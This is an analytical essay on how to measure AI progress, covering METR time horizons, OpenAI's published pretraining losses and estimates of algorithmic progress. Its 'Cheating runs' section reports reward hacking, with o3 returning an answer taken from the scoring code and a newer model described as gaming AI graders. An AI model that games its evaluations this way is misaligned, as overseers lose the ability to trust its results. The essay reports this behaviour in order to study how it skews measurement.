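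Company announcements call for even more caution. Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (2026) compared copies of OpenAI's launch page for GPT-6 Astra. On the hardest tier of FrontierMath, the page first listed Fable 5.1 at 87.8%, then at 78% within three hours, and later at 83%. Astra's score stayed at 97.6%. The changes affected Astra's apparent lead on launch day but have no bearing on whether it improved on earlier OpenAI models.

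### Cheating runs

An agent can also pass a test by tampering with it. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (METR, 2025) describes a run in which OpenAI's o3 was supposed to make a program faster, but instead found the correct answer that the scoring code had already computed and returned it. METR caught o3 cheating in 0.7% of runs on one large set of software tasks and in 30% of runs on a small set of research-engineering tasks.

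METR counts the cheating it detects as failure. Undetected cheating would distort the results most on the research-engineering tasks, which the second figure covers. These tasks take people about eight hours, and METR has few tasks of that length, so a few unnoticed cheats could lengthen a model's measured time horizon considerably.

The problem persists with better models. Mowshowitz warns that GPT-6.2 Astra is prone to reward hacking and very good at producing output that an AI grader will rate highly. That is a reason to prefer results judged by people, some of which are available.

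### What a 50% success rate is worth

Few employers would consider a 50% success rate competent, so METR also reports an 80% horizon, the task length at which a model succeeds 80% of the time. The expected gap between the 50% and 80% horizons depends on how agents fail.

The simplest assumption is that an agent runs the same risk of a fatal mistake in every minute of a task. The philosopher Toby Ord explored this idea in *Is there a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* (2025). If r is the failure rate, the chance of finishing a task of length t is e^(−rt). The 50% horizon is then −ln 0.5 / r and the 80% horizon is −ln 0.8 / r. Dividing the second by the first removes r:

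ln 0.8 / ln 0.5 = 0.223 / 0.693 ≈ 0.32

On METR's original suite, Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes. A constant failure rate would put its 80% horizon at about 93 minutes, but METR measured 27 minutes, about 9% of the 50% horizon. The slightly older GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had an 80% horizon of 32 minutes, so Opus 4.5 showed no gain over it by that standard.

METR's explanation is that Opus 4.5 has an unusually flat success curve because it does comparatively well on long tasks. The time a task takes a person is then a weak guide to whether the model will complete it. Extending the fitted curve to 99% success shrinks the horizon to about 7 seconds, whereas a constant failure rate would give roughly 4 minutes. The 7-second figure isn't reliable, since a few badly specified short tasks could produce it, but it shows that a 50% horizon of nearly five hours is weak evidence of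 dependable work.

The word "reliably" is also ambiguous, because a model that succeeds at half of five-hour tasks might have an even chance at each one, or it might always succeed at half of them and always fail at the rest. In the first case, a user who can recognise a successful attempt can raise the success rate to 87.5% by running the model three times. In the second, retrying doesn't help, but a user who learns which tasks the model can do can rely on it for those.

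Repeated trials can help tell these apart. OpenAI says that on AA-AnalystAgent, a test of work with spreadsheets and reports, GPT-6.2 Astra answered 62.5% of the questions correctly on all five attempts. If every question were equally hard and the attempts independent, that would require 91% accuracy on each attempt. If the model instead always got the same questions right and the others wrong, its accuracy on a single attempt would be 62.5%. Publishing the single-attempt score as well would show which case is closer to the truth.

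Reliability is still low, but it has improved. In METR's February 2026 estimates, the 80% horizon grew from 37 seconds for GPT-4 to 63 minutes for Opus 4.6, a hundredfold rise in three years. It grew more slowly than the 50% horizon, falling from about a sixth of its length to a fourteenth. The 80% figures are also better supported, because METR has plenty of tasks that take people about an hour.

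### Real research tasks and paid projects

Naam (2026), in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, read OpenAI's chart of its agents' success at real research tasks as flat. He later made a narrower complaint, that the 80% horizon on those tasks lags behind the forecasts. This is compatible with the doubling OpenAI reported on tasks of two to four hours.

An 80% horizon depends on the tasks at which agents succeed 80% of the time, and a rise in success rate from 23% to 46% stays below that threshold. That rise would make a big difference to a researcher who checks every result but little to a manager who wants to hand over work without checking it.

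Naam's argument about the level of capability is stronger. If agents succeed 46% of the time at tasks of two to four hours, their 50% horizon on OpenAI's real work is at most a few hours, whereas METR's tasks give at least 16 hours for a model from the spring. The comparison is rough, because the models differ and OpenAI estimated its own task lengths. Naam expects AI to progress very fast by the standards of almost any other technology, but he disputes the forecast that it will soon improve itself at a runaway pace.

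The Remote Labor Index, from Scale AI and the Center for AI Safety, tests AI agents on real freelance projects in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis. Human judges decide whether a paying client would accept the work, so the results don't depend on automatic marking or on AI companies' reports about themselves. *AI still fails at completing real-life work tasks, study finds* (Jones, 2025) reported that the best agent at the October 2025 launch, Manus, produced acceptable work on 2.5% of projects. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* later reported rates of 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 15.8% for Claude Fable 5.

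That is a sixfold rise on a human-graded test, though Fable 5 still failed more than 80% of the projects. The newer models also ran with a stronger harness, which may explain part of the gain.

Epoch found a similar gap in its own work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from Epoch's work, and none met the standard Epoch expects of employees, including the two that led its own index. Early users of GPT-6.2 Astra were also mostly unimpressed, by Mowshowitz's count, although several people with hard mathematical problems praised it. The technology company Every found it a step back for writing. Reactions to Fable 5.2 were warmer. The business professor Ethan Mollick, in One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, called it almost an AGI and said that its remaining gaps were no longer a matter of simple errors. A high index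 score is compatible with all of these verdicts because it measures how often a model meets a test's criteria, while an employer also wants someone who works out what the criteria should be.

### More code, few more releases

If models are improving quickly, we should see more finished work. Demirer, Musolff and Yang looked for it in software and found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but releases by only 30%, with no corresponding increase in downloads, according to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity* (2026). The effect shrank at each stage, from writing code to releasing software to users downloading it.

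Ordinary bottlenecks could produce much of this. An increase of 180% means 2.8 times as much coding. Suppose that writing code takes 36% of the labour behind a release, and the rest goes on choosing what to build, reviewing and testing. If AI speeds up only the coding, by 2.8 times, the whole job takes about 77% as long as before, and the team can ship 30% more. The 36% is an illustration chosen to fit, but it isn't outlandish. Downloads are also limited by how much new software users have a use for.

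There is also evidence for another explanation, the poor quality of AI-generated work. *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* (2026), a summary of METR's research, reports that human maintainers rejected half of the code changes that had passed SWE-bench's automatic checks because of problems with quality and house style. Someone has to find and fix such faults before a release. In a survey that Jones cites, 40% of 1,150 American workers said that in the past month they had received low-quality AI-generated work that they or a colleague had to spend time redoing.

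Neither explanation amounts to a stall in capability. Showing a stall would require comparing one year's models with the next year's on the same work and finding no difference. Demirer, Musolff and Yang instead estimated how AI tools affect output. If reviewers remain the bottleneck, releases could barely increase even if a model doubled in ability. A future surge in releases would not by itself prove that models had improved either, because firms may just have learned to use them better. Firms were still working out how to use electric motors decades after the motors became available, and output grew as they learned.

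## Did pretraining reach a plateau?

The insiders who talked to reporters about Orion in November 2024 were describing pretraining. Test scores have risen since then, but they also reflect post-training, inference compute and the harness, so we can't tell from them whether the insiders were right. To check their account, outsiders need the loss of the base models, which have been pretrained but not trained further. AI companies typically treat those figures as trade secrets, as Hindustan Times noted when Jakub Pachocki published OpenAI's in November 2026. He published them to propose common limits on AI development, but they also bear directly on the plateau claim.

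### Thirteen base models

OpenAI measured each model's log-perplexity (another name for the loss) on a fixed snapshot of its own codebase, held out of training. The values are far lower than Chinchilla's 1.97, but the two aren't comparable. The next token is easier to guess in code than in ordinary prose, because variable names recur and open brackets have to be closed.

OpenAI gives figures for GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and a recent model that it credits with a series of mathematical results. *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, a Chinese news report from IT之家, gives four more from Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, who led the 2020 scaling-law paper. Kaplan compared each model's loss with its score on the AECI, Anthropic's in-house version of the Epoch Capabilities Index.

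| Model | Released | Log-perplexity | AECI |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 (first ChatGPT) | November 2022 | about 0.99 | – |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | about 0.91 | – |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | December 2024 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 0.876 | 137 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 0.902 | 149 |
| Model behind the mathematical results | in use by November 2026 | about 0.76 | – |

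Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, describes the rest of the plot. GPT-5.2 came out almost three years after GPT-4 but was hardly better at predicting code. Improvement resumed with GPT-5.3, and GPT-5.5 roughly matched GPT-4.5. GPT-6.2 was far better than GPT-5.2, and an unreleased internal model was better still.

The differences look tiny, so it helps to convert them into probabilities. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) explains log-perplexity with natural logarithms, the usual convention in the field. If OpenAI follows it, a loss of 0.91 means that the model typically gave the correct token a probability of 0.40 (e^(−0.91)), and a loss of 0.76 means a typical probability of 0.47. The gain compounds, so across 100 tokens of code the newer model gives the correct sequence about three million times (e^15) the probability that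 GPT-4 gave it. Pachocki prefers to think of a language model as a compressor, and in those terms the newer model could store the same code in about 16% less space.

By contrast, the loss fell by about 0.008 in the two years from GPT-4 to o3. Because OpenAI rounds GPT-4's value to two decimal places, the true drop could be anywhere from 0.003 to 0.013. Within that period, from GPT-4o to o3, the AECI rose by 22 points while the loss stayed almost constant. GPT-4.5 had a clearly lower loss than o3 but scored 12 points lower on the AECI. Mowshowitz concludes that OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from post-training and the move to reasoning models, apart from GPT-4.5's larger size. The table supports that conclusion for the models it covers.

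### How sharp was the turn in 2026?

Two days after Raschka's post, METR published *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), which plots the losses against release dates and fits two straight lines that meet in February 2026. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year before then and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. The fit excludes OpenAI's unreleased internal model, so that model did not contribute to the steeper slope.

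The average of 0.022 overstates progress in the middle of the period. About 0.08 of the early improvement came between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which OpenAI released less than four months apart. From GPT-4 to o3, the rate was nearer 0.004 a year. The case that OpenAI's pretraining stood still is therefore stronger than it appears from METR's fitted line.

But how sharp the turn looks also depends on which models we compare. Suppose we track only OpenAI's lowest loss to date, ignoring later models that did worse. In the 27 months from ChatGPT's launch to GPT-4.5, that record fell by 0.114. In the next 21 months or less, it fell by another 0.116, to about 0.76. By this count, the pace rose by something like a third to a half, not sevenfold. The record still stayed flat for a long time between GPT-4 and GPT-4.5, but much of the apparent leap in early 2026 was OpenAI returning to the level of GPT-4.5,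 which it had found too expensive to keep selling.

The Epoch Capabilities Index kept rising at close to its earlier pace over the same period. Pretraining may have contributed more of the gains in 2026, and reinforcement learning less, than in 2025, which would leave the overall pace much the same. Or the fall in loss on OpenAI's code may exaggerate how much the base models improved. The index can't distinguish between these explanations because it scores only finished models.

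### The unknown floor

How much pretraining progress does a fall from 0.91 to 0.76 represent? The answer depends on the irreducible loss E, which OpenAI says it does not know for its codebase. Take the exponent of 0.05 from the early scaling law, apply it to the part of the loss above the floor, and ask how much more compute would produce the same fall with the method unchanged:

compute ratio = ((0.91 − E) / (0.76 − E))^(1/0.05)

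The ratio is about 37 if the floor is 0, about 280 if it is 0.3, and about 9,000 if it is 0.5. The exponent is only illustrative, because Kaplan and colleagues fitted it to small models on web text and OpenAI has not published one for its own code. Even so, the range is wide enough to change the conclusion. Stanford HAI's estimate that AI computing power grows 3.3-fold a year implies growth of about 80-fold between GPT-4's release and November 2026. If OpenAI's training runs grew as fast as the total, that growth could account for a ratio of 37 without any better methods. It would fall far short of 9,000, so better methods or better data would have had to supply most of the difference.

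The floor also affects how we should judge GPT-4.5. OpenAI's earlier flagship models each used roughly a hundred times the compute of the one before, so half a step in the numbering suggests about ten times the compute of GPT-4, though the actual figure is undisclosed. At that compute, the illustrative law predicts a loss of 0.81 if the floor is 0, which would make GPT-4.5's 0.876 a serious shortfall. If the floor is 0.5, it predicts 0.865, which GPT-4.5 nearly reached. GPT-4.5 did more than any other model to persuade people that pretraining had stopped working, but it may have performed about as the scaling law predicted.

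The choice of floor makes little difference for the flat years. By the same formula, the step from GPT-4 to o3 corresponds to about 1.2 times the compute with a floor of 0 and about 1.5 times with a floor of 0.5, both very small increases for two years.

Pachocki warns that progress will appear to slow as models approach the floor, and that smaller reductions in loss will then accompany larger leaps in intelligence. Unless something is wrong with the measurement, the values after late 2025 show that 0.90 was not close to the floor, although the curve at the time might have suggested it was.

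### Could the shape be an artefact?

According to Mowshowitz, the philosopher Toby Ord is concerned that the shape of the graph comes from the way OpenAI measured it. Mowshowitz doubts this but accepts that it is possible. Several features of the series could distort its shape, though not all in the same direction.

One of them is the tokenizer, the software that cuts text into tokens. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 used cl100k, which has a vocabulary of about 100,000 tokens, and with GPT-4o OpenAI moved to o200k, which has about twice as many. With a larger vocabulary, each token can cover more text. The model then makes fewer but harder predictions per file, so the average loss per token rises even if the model predicts the file as a whole equally well. If the new tokens covered 5% more code on average, a model that would have scored 0.861 with the old tokenizer would score 0.904 with the new one. An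 uncorrected switch could therefore have hidden a real improvement in 2024 and made progress in the flat years look slower than it was. It would not explain the fall in loss in 2026, which would require a switch back to shorter tokens. Reporting the loss per character instead of per token would remove the problem.

Training data is a more serious worry because it could account for some of the fall. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models on web collections from different years. Because the training data varied, they compared the models on ten benchmarks rather than by loss on one fixed dataset. OpenAI's series has the same problem. If the company put much more code into its training mix in 2026, the loss on its codebase would drop, but the models might be no better at predicting anything else. Raschka mentions working out how much code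 to include as an ordinary part of improving pretraining. OpenAI concedes that predicting code is a poor guide to the abilities of GPT-2 and GPT-3, given what it trained them on. It says it chose the codebase because it relies on those loss figures most today, and it suggests using general text to compare old models with new ones. A second curve showing loss on general text would be the most useful addition to the series.

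The held-out set is also small, which OpenAI admits, according to Mowshowitz. Small samples produce noisy averages, but every model was tested on the same sample, so an unusually hard file would raise all the scores together. Noise could easily explain the difference between 0.904 and 0.902, but it is much less likely to explain a difference of 0.14. The set's narrowness is a bigger problem than noise, because one company's code has its own libraries and conventions, which a model can become familiar with.

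The dates can also mislead, because METR's horizontal axis shows when OpenAI released each model, which may be many months after pretraining finished. If OpenAI trained two models a year apart but released them six months apart, the slope between them would look twice as steep as the underlying progress. A company that shortened its testing period in 2026, or released several delayed models close together, would appear to be progressing faster. Raschka would like to see the same plot with training FLOP on the horizontal axis, which would also show whether OpenAI was getting a lower loss from the same compute or simply using more of it.

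No outsider can repeat the measurement, because the code is private. Pachocki was also arguing for limits on development, and a steep recent fall makes limits look more urgent. But publishing the measurement gave OpenAI's competitors a clearer view of its position, and the company says it has tracked this kind of measure for years. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) replied by publishing Anthropic's pretraining losses, which also fall over time. He objects to basing a limit on loss, partly because developers could manipulate it once a limit depended on it. That risk is a reason to trust values recorded before anyone proposed such a limit more than values recorded under one.

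The 2026 fall is probably real, though its size is uncertain. OpenAI reports that its models began producing groundbreaking answers to open mathematical problems when it moved to the base model at 0.76. OpenAI is describing its own results, and post-training may have improved at the same time, but a change in the tokenizer would not explain the new mathematical answers.

### Why OpenAI's curve was flat

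OpenAI mostly did not keep making its pretraining runs much larger, so a flat loss curve would be weaker evidence of a plateau than if it had. *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, published by the news site Transformer in late 2025, reported Epoch's estimate that GPT-5 used less pretraining compute than GPT-4.5. GPT-5 would have needed about 10^27 FLOP to continue the earlier pattern of hundredfold increases.

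OpenAI did not have the chips for that. Josh You, a data analyst at Epoch, estimated that the company had around 500,000 GPUs at the start of 2025, and that a run of 10^27 FLOP would take at least 200,000 of them and probably more. In practice, the run would have tied up about half the company's chips for three months. OpenAI needed those chips to run experiments and to answer users' questions, which by one estimate took 44% of its compute. Josh You thought it would have been "pretty irresponsible" to use so many for one model. A hundredfold step every two years requires capacity to grow tenfold each year, which he considered unrealistic.

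Researchers had also found more efficient ways to turn compute into performance. You believes that OpenAI judged GPT-4.5 to be worse at coding than Claude 3.6 Sonnet, a smaller model from Anthropic, and regarded this as a disaster. GPT-4.5 scores four points higher than that model on the AECI, so the large training run did improve overall capability, but it provided less of what paying customers wanted than a good post-training programme on a smaller model could.

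Some of the points on the plot may not represent new pretraining. GPT-4o and o1 have the same loss to three decimal places, which is what we would expect if OpenAI built o1 by further training GPT-4o's base model. When a developer reuses a base model while working on something other than pretraining, the line stays flat regardless of what another pretraining run would have achieved.

Developers also had reason to accept a flat loss if the model was cheaper to run. Patel and Han note that leading models train on up to 100 times as much data as the Chinchilla rule recommends for their size. This wastes training compute, but it yields a smaller model that costs less to run, both for users and during reinforcement learning. GPT-4o matched GPT-4's loss and OpenAI sold it at a much lower price, but a plot of loss against time would show no progress.

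The pseudonymous forum user gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, gives a less flattering account, in which OpenAI tried and failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then solved its problems and released two years of accumulated research at once, on hardware that had kept growing. The timing fits this account, since OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described a model code-named Spud, from about March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition together, and March is close to METR's breakpoint. Another five or six months passed between Spud and the base model that gw connects with GPT-6.2 Astra, longer than the three to four months that outsiders usually estimate for the largest training runs. gw criticises METR for leaving this explanation out of its report and thinks it should be the default.

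gw offers this as a guess, and part of it rests on what people in the field take to be common knowledge. It is still a better starting point than a permanent change of pace, because it needs no new cause. OpenAI's own explanation is similar, since it mostly credits long-term investments in research and compute. The account also has a testable consequence. If the steep fall came from a backlog, it should ease once OpenAI has used the backlog up, and METR's slope of 0.156 a year would then be a poor guide to later years.

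The sceptics of 2024 deserve more credit if OpenAI tried to scale up pretraining and failed than if it chose to spend its chips elsewhere. In the first case, the insiders quoted in the press were describing a real technical obstacle, though OpenAI later got past it. In the second, they were describing a business decision, and "scaling has stopped working" was the wrong way to put it. Both accounts may be partly true.

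### How far the plateau claim holds

The claim holds for every base model that OpenAI released from GPT-4 in March 2023 to GPT-5.2 in December 2025, except GPT-4.5. When Sutskever said in November 2024 that the gains from scaling up pretraining had plateaued, that was a fair description of his former company's products. The Orion reports also look accurate, since GPT-4.5's loss was only 0.034 lower than GPT-4's, less than half of GPT-4's improvement on GPT-3.5.

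Raschka, on the other side, says he maintained throughout 2025 that pretraining was boring but not plateauing. OpenAI's series supports his view of 2026 and of what was possible in principle, but not of the models OpenAI was releasing in 2025, since GPT-5.2 predicted code hardly better than GPT-4 had.

Pretraining loss stayed nearly constant for two years, but it had not reached a limit. It then fell more with the next year's models than at any other point in the series, although many people had inferred from the flat period that larger pretraining runs would bring little further improvement. AI progress also continued during those two years, as OpenAI's finished models improved quickly throughout.

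The evidence for Anthropic covers a shorter period, eight months, and a single line of mid-sized models. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet, released between June 2024 and February 2025, had almost the same pretraining loss, while their AECI scores rose from 130 to 133 and then 140, the same pattern as at OpenAI. According to IT之家, Kaplan also disclosed that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 used less than 10^26 FLOP of training compute, and many used far less. That is under a tenth of what GPT-5 would have needed to stay on the old trend, so Anthropic reached the top of the capability rankings without the enormous runs whose returns were in dispute. The two companies' losses can't be compared directly because they train on different data and use different tokenizers. Mowshowitz has called on Google to publish its figures too, and until it does, outsiders can't tell whether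 its base models went through a similar flat period.

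## How much progress comes from computing power and how much from new methods?

Outsiders can't tell how much of the 2026 fall in OpenAI's loss came from computing power and how much from new methods. Researchers have more evidence from models whose size, training data and test results are public, but their estimates of how fast methods improve still range from about 1.6-fold to 60-fold a year. Much of the disagreement is about what to count as a method.

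### Compute-equivalent gain

The usual measure of a new method's benefit is its compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which it cuts the compute needed to reach the same performance. If the old method needs 1,000 units of compute to reach some loss and the new one needs 100, the gain is 10. The same two methods can have a different gain at another scale. If the old method needs 1,000,000 units to reach a lower loss and the new one needs 10,000, the gain is 100.

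The gain is therefore a function of compute, f(C), rather than a single number. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, define it so that the new method with compute C/f(C) performs as well as the old method with compute C. If the part of the loss above the floor falls as C^(−a) with the old method and as C^(−b) with the new one, then

f(C) ∝ C^(1 − a/b)

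When the exponents a and b are equal, the gain is the same at every scale. When b is larger, the gain grows with compute, and researchers call the improvement scale-dependent.

Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* gives an example of a method that helped small models and one that mainly helped larger ones. Layer normalization, which keeps the numbers inside a network within a steady range, sped up the small networks of 2016 and is still widely used. Multi-query attention, which saves memory, did little for the small models on which researchers tried it in 2019 but became important as models grew.

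### The 22,000-fold estimate

The best-known estimate comes from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, in *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024). They collected published results for more than 200 language models from 2012 to 2023, all tested on the same few collections of text. They then took the Chinchilla law and replaced the parameters N and tokens D with effective amounts that grow every year:

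N_eff = N · e^(g(Y − Y₀))

D_eff = D · e^(h(Y − Y₀))

Y is the year of publication, Y₀ is a reference year, and g and h are the yearly growth rates of efficiency. If a model from 2022 has a lower loss than a model from 2018 with the same N and D, the fit attributes the difference to better methods. Ho and colleagues tried about 90 versions of the formula and concluded that the compute needed for a given loss had halved roughly every eight months, with a plausible range of under 2 months to 22 months.

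The figure of 22,000 comes from extending that trend over the nine years from 2014 to 2023. At 7.5 months per halving, that makes 14.4 halvings, and 2^14.4 is about 22,000. Ho and colleagues call the extrapolation naive. They never saw a gain of even 10,000 in their data, and they warned that recent inventions might do little for very small models. Over the same years, the compute that developers spent on training grew about a millionfold. Because the gains multiply, it is natural to divide the credit by logarithms, and on that basis compute supplied about 58% of the combined growth.

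It is doubtful that the fit can separate the two, because larger models and better methods arrived together. *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* (Whitfill, 2025) points out that the formula assumes every company has equally good methods in a given year. If the companies with the most data also had the best methods, the fit attributes some of the gains from methods to data, and methods improved faster than Ho and colleagues found. But if companies with better methods used less data because they were already ahead, the fit overstates how fast methods improved. Whitfill simulated the problem with a true improvement of 45% a year. The estimate was 16.5% when data and the quality of methods had a moderate positive correlation, and 93% when the correlation was negative.

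The fit of Ho and colleagues may overestimate progress from new methods. It gives an exponent for data of about 0.04, whereas experiments that hold the method fixed give about 0.37. With so small an exponent, extra data looks almost useless, so the fit attributes falling losses to better methods instead. Taken at face value, the mismatch means that the estimated growth rate is about nine times too high. Because the rate compounds, correcting it would reduce the gain of 22,000 to its ninth root, about 3. That is too low, since experiments on tiny networks already show a gain of nearly 8. Whitfill treats the ninefold figure as a first pass because the studies differ in many other ways.

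### What the small experiments found

Researchers running an experiment can change the method while holding everything else fixed, which they can't do when studying models that have already been published. In a set of tests called ablations, Gundlach and colleagues trained a transformer with 3.6 million parameters, swapped in older components one at a time, and measured how much more compute each version needed to reach a loss of 5.3.

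Most of the components mattered little:

| Newer component | Older alternative | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Normalisation before each operation | normalisation after it | 1.87 |
| AdamW, a rule for adjusting parameters | plain gradient descent | 1.67 |
| Rotary encoding of word positions | sinusoidal encoding | 1.44 |
| SwiGLU activation function | GeLU | 1.17 |
| Newer learning-rate schedules | older schedules | under 1.05 |

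The combined gains were also smaller than the separate gains implied. Going from an LSTM, the older type of network, to a modern transformer cut the compute by a factor of 7.9, but multiplying the separate effects gives 21.7. When the team reverted four newer components at once, the transformer's compute efficiency fell by a factor of 1.33, against a predicted 3.55. This is probably because the parts of a modern model suit one another, so an old part does more harm there than in the network it came from. Testing parts one at a time would then exaggerate what each one contributed.

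Gundlach and colleagues then included published estimates for three improvements they had not tested. Mixture-of-experts designs, which use only some of the network's parameters for each token, might be worth a factor of 2, better data a factor of 3, and better tokenizers a factor of 1.6. Combined with the gains they had tested, these give a factor of about 76. If the 22,000 figure is correct, a factor of about 290 remains unexplained.

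### Gains that grow with scale

To look for the missing factor, the team trained transformers of 1.6 to 29 million parameters and LSTMs of 1.6 to 20.5 million. They tuned the learning rate for each type and fitted power laws to the part of the loss above a floor of 1.9. The exponent was 0.093 for the modern transformer, 0.089 for a transformer with components from around 2017, and 0.067 for the LSTM. The switch from LSTMs to transformers therefore made the loss fall faster with scale, while later refinements made transformers slightly better at every scale.

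With these exponents, 1 − a/b is 0.28, so each tenfold increase in the LSTM's compute should multiply the transformer's advantage by about 1.9. The measurements match this prediction. The transformer was 7.9 times as efficient at a loss of 3.4 above the floor and 29 times as efficient at 2.5, which takes an LSTM about a hundred times more compute to reach. When Gundlach and colleagues extended the curves to the compute levels of 2017, the transformer was about 77 times as efficient.

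The correction of Kaplan's scaling rule by Hoffmann and colleagues also yields larger gains at larger scale. Under Kaplan's rule, parameters grow with compute (C) as C^0.73 and training tokens only as C^0.27, so the imbalance worsens as budgets rise. Gundlach and colleagues assumed that Hoffmann and colleagues' Chinchilla law is true and calculated how much compute following Kaplan's rule would waste. Their formula gives a gain of about 1.2 at 10^20 FLOP and 3.7 at 1.3 × 10^22, the budget they use for 2023.

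At that budget, their full account of the gains over an LSTM is

352 (transformer) × 3.7 (Chinchilla correction) × 2.6 (everything else) ≈ 3,360

In logarithms, the two scale-dependent changes make up almost all of it:

ln(352 × 3.7) / ln(3,360) = 7.17 / 8.12 ≈ 88%

The transformer alone accounts for 72%. The total is still 6.5 times smaller than 22,000, and the real gap is probably larger, because Gundlach and colleagues count from 2012, while the 22,000 covers only the nine years from 2014. Over eleven years, the same trend would give nearly 200,000. Data and tokenizers, which the total leaves out, might account for a factor of 5.

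### How far to trust the extrapolation

Every model in these experiments had fewer than 30 million parameters, while Chinchilla had 70 billion. At six operations per parameter per token, the largest transformer run took roughly 2 × 10^17 FLOP. The 2023 budget is about 65,000 times larger, so a small error in an exponent can greatly change the estimate. Even with the curves fixed to the measured loss at 10^16 FLOP, changing the gap between the two exponents by 25% moves the total gain from 3,360 to as low as 485 or as high as 35,860. The transformer and the Chinchilla correction account for most of the gain throughout that range, so the ranking is more reliable than the total.

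The study's figures have already changed once. An earlier version put the gain above 20,000 at 10^23 FLOP, according to Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Anson Ho's review of estimates in this field.

The split between the two large factors is also uncertain. Gundlach and colleagues used the Chinchilla constants published by Hoffmann and colleagues. Using the corrected constants from Besiroglu and colleagues lowers the result of the same calculation from 3.7 to about 2.4. That would attribute more of the gain to the transformer but leave the product of the two factors unchanged, because the team measured well-balanced transformers and worked backwards to the unbalanced ones. No one knows how many developers followed Kaplan's rule in practice, either.

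The transformer's true advantage could be smaller or larger than 352. It could be smaller because researchers have spent years learning how to scale transformers and have published very little on scaling LSTMs, so better LSTM settings might narrow the gap. It could be larger because the team trained on passages of only 128 tokens, and transformers may gain more on longer ones. Counting operations also leaves out time. An LSTM must process a passage token by token, whereas a transformer can process all the tokens of a training passage at once and keep thousands of chips busy, so part of its value was that it let developers use so much compute.

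### Why "scale or ideas" is partly a false choice

If these results are even roughly right, a developer in 2023 who had stayed with LSTMs would have needed about 1,300 times the compute to match a well-balanced transformer. This strongly supports the methods claim, since scaling the old design would have achieved far less. But the new methods gave large gains only to developers who also had a lot of compute. With only 10^15 FLOP available, a developer using every innovation the team tested would have been about eight times as compute-efficient as with an LSTM.

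The finding is a problem both for defenders of scaling and for sceptics who think progress rests on a steady supply of clever tricks. Compute alone can't account for the returns of the past decade, because their size depended on the invention of a new architecture. But most of the gain in this account comes from just two ideas, both published. The large gain from one change of architecture is some reason to look for another, though it doesn't show that another is necessary now.

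The result also means that a rising curve of "algorithmic progress" is weak evidence that researchers are still finding better methods, unless the baseline is recent. For a series of mixture-of-experts transformers, each trained with more compute than the last, Gundlach and colleagues find that the efficiency gain grows by about 63% a year when measured against LSTMs but stays at a factor of 2 when measured against ordinary transformers. The models are the same in both cases, and no new methods are introduced during the series. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* adds that, for the same reason, past rates of progress may be a poor guide to future ones. If compute stopped growing, part of the measured progress in methods would stop too.

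### Why the yearly rates range so widely

Later studies replaced loss with test scores, and their rates are higher. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, used the combined scale behind the Epoch Capabilities Index. They first asked how much capability rises with compute when the recipe stays the same, using three generations of Meta's Llama models, each of which came in several sizes. The average slope was k = 0.168 points per unit of log compute. Leading models gained a further 0.297 points a year that compute did not explain. Matching that gain with compute alone would take a yearly factor of

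e^(0.297 / 0.168) ≈ 6

The slope appears in the exponent, so small changes in it greatly change the estimated gain. The estimate is about 4 times a year using the Llama 2 models and about 20 times using the Llama 3.1 models, and the full range of uncertainty is 1 to 50 times. Ho and colleagues could not explain why Llama 3.1 differed so much. They also assumed that the gain was the same at every scale, because they lacked the data to test this.

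*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the technical governance team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), gives the highest figures. It estimates that the compute needed to match an existing capability falls by a factor of 16 to 60 each year. It fits trend lines to the most compute-efficient models of 2023 to 2025 and includes gains from post-training.

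Catching up is easier than leading, partly because a follower can train a model on the outputs of a better "teacher" model, a technique called distillation. According to Epoch AI, an early example, DistilBERT, kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities with 3% of the teacher's training compute. Estimates of this kind usually leave out the compute that went into the teacher. Reasoning models also use more compute when they answer, which a count of training FLOP doesn't include, and test questions are more likely to have appeared in newer models' training data. MIRI's figures may well describe how fast followers catch up, but they overstate what a leading developer gains from methods alone.

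Extrapolating from a handful of models can also give absurd results. GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4, performed similarly and used about a fifth of the training compute. If that rate continued for a year, the compute needed for similar performance would fall by a factor of 5^12, or about 240 million.

Agreement between studies can also mislead. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* compares three estimates of algorithmic progress, all near 3 times a year, and argues that they have little to do with one another. Two are about training, and the third is about the cost of running models, which fell mostly because companies distilled their best models into small ones.

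### Better data and post-training

In studies of published models, "algorithmic progress" is whatever remains after subtracting compute. Beren Millidge argues in *Most algorithmic progress is data progress* that most of this remainder is better training data. Patel and Han ran the most direct test in September 2026. They combined public training recipes and public data collections from 2019 to 2025, using up to 10^19 FLOP per run. Switching from GPT-2's recipe to that of OLMo 2, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, gave a 3.7-fold gain. Switching from OpenWebText, a small set of pages linked from Reddit, to the heavily filtered UltraFineWeb gave a 12-fold gain.

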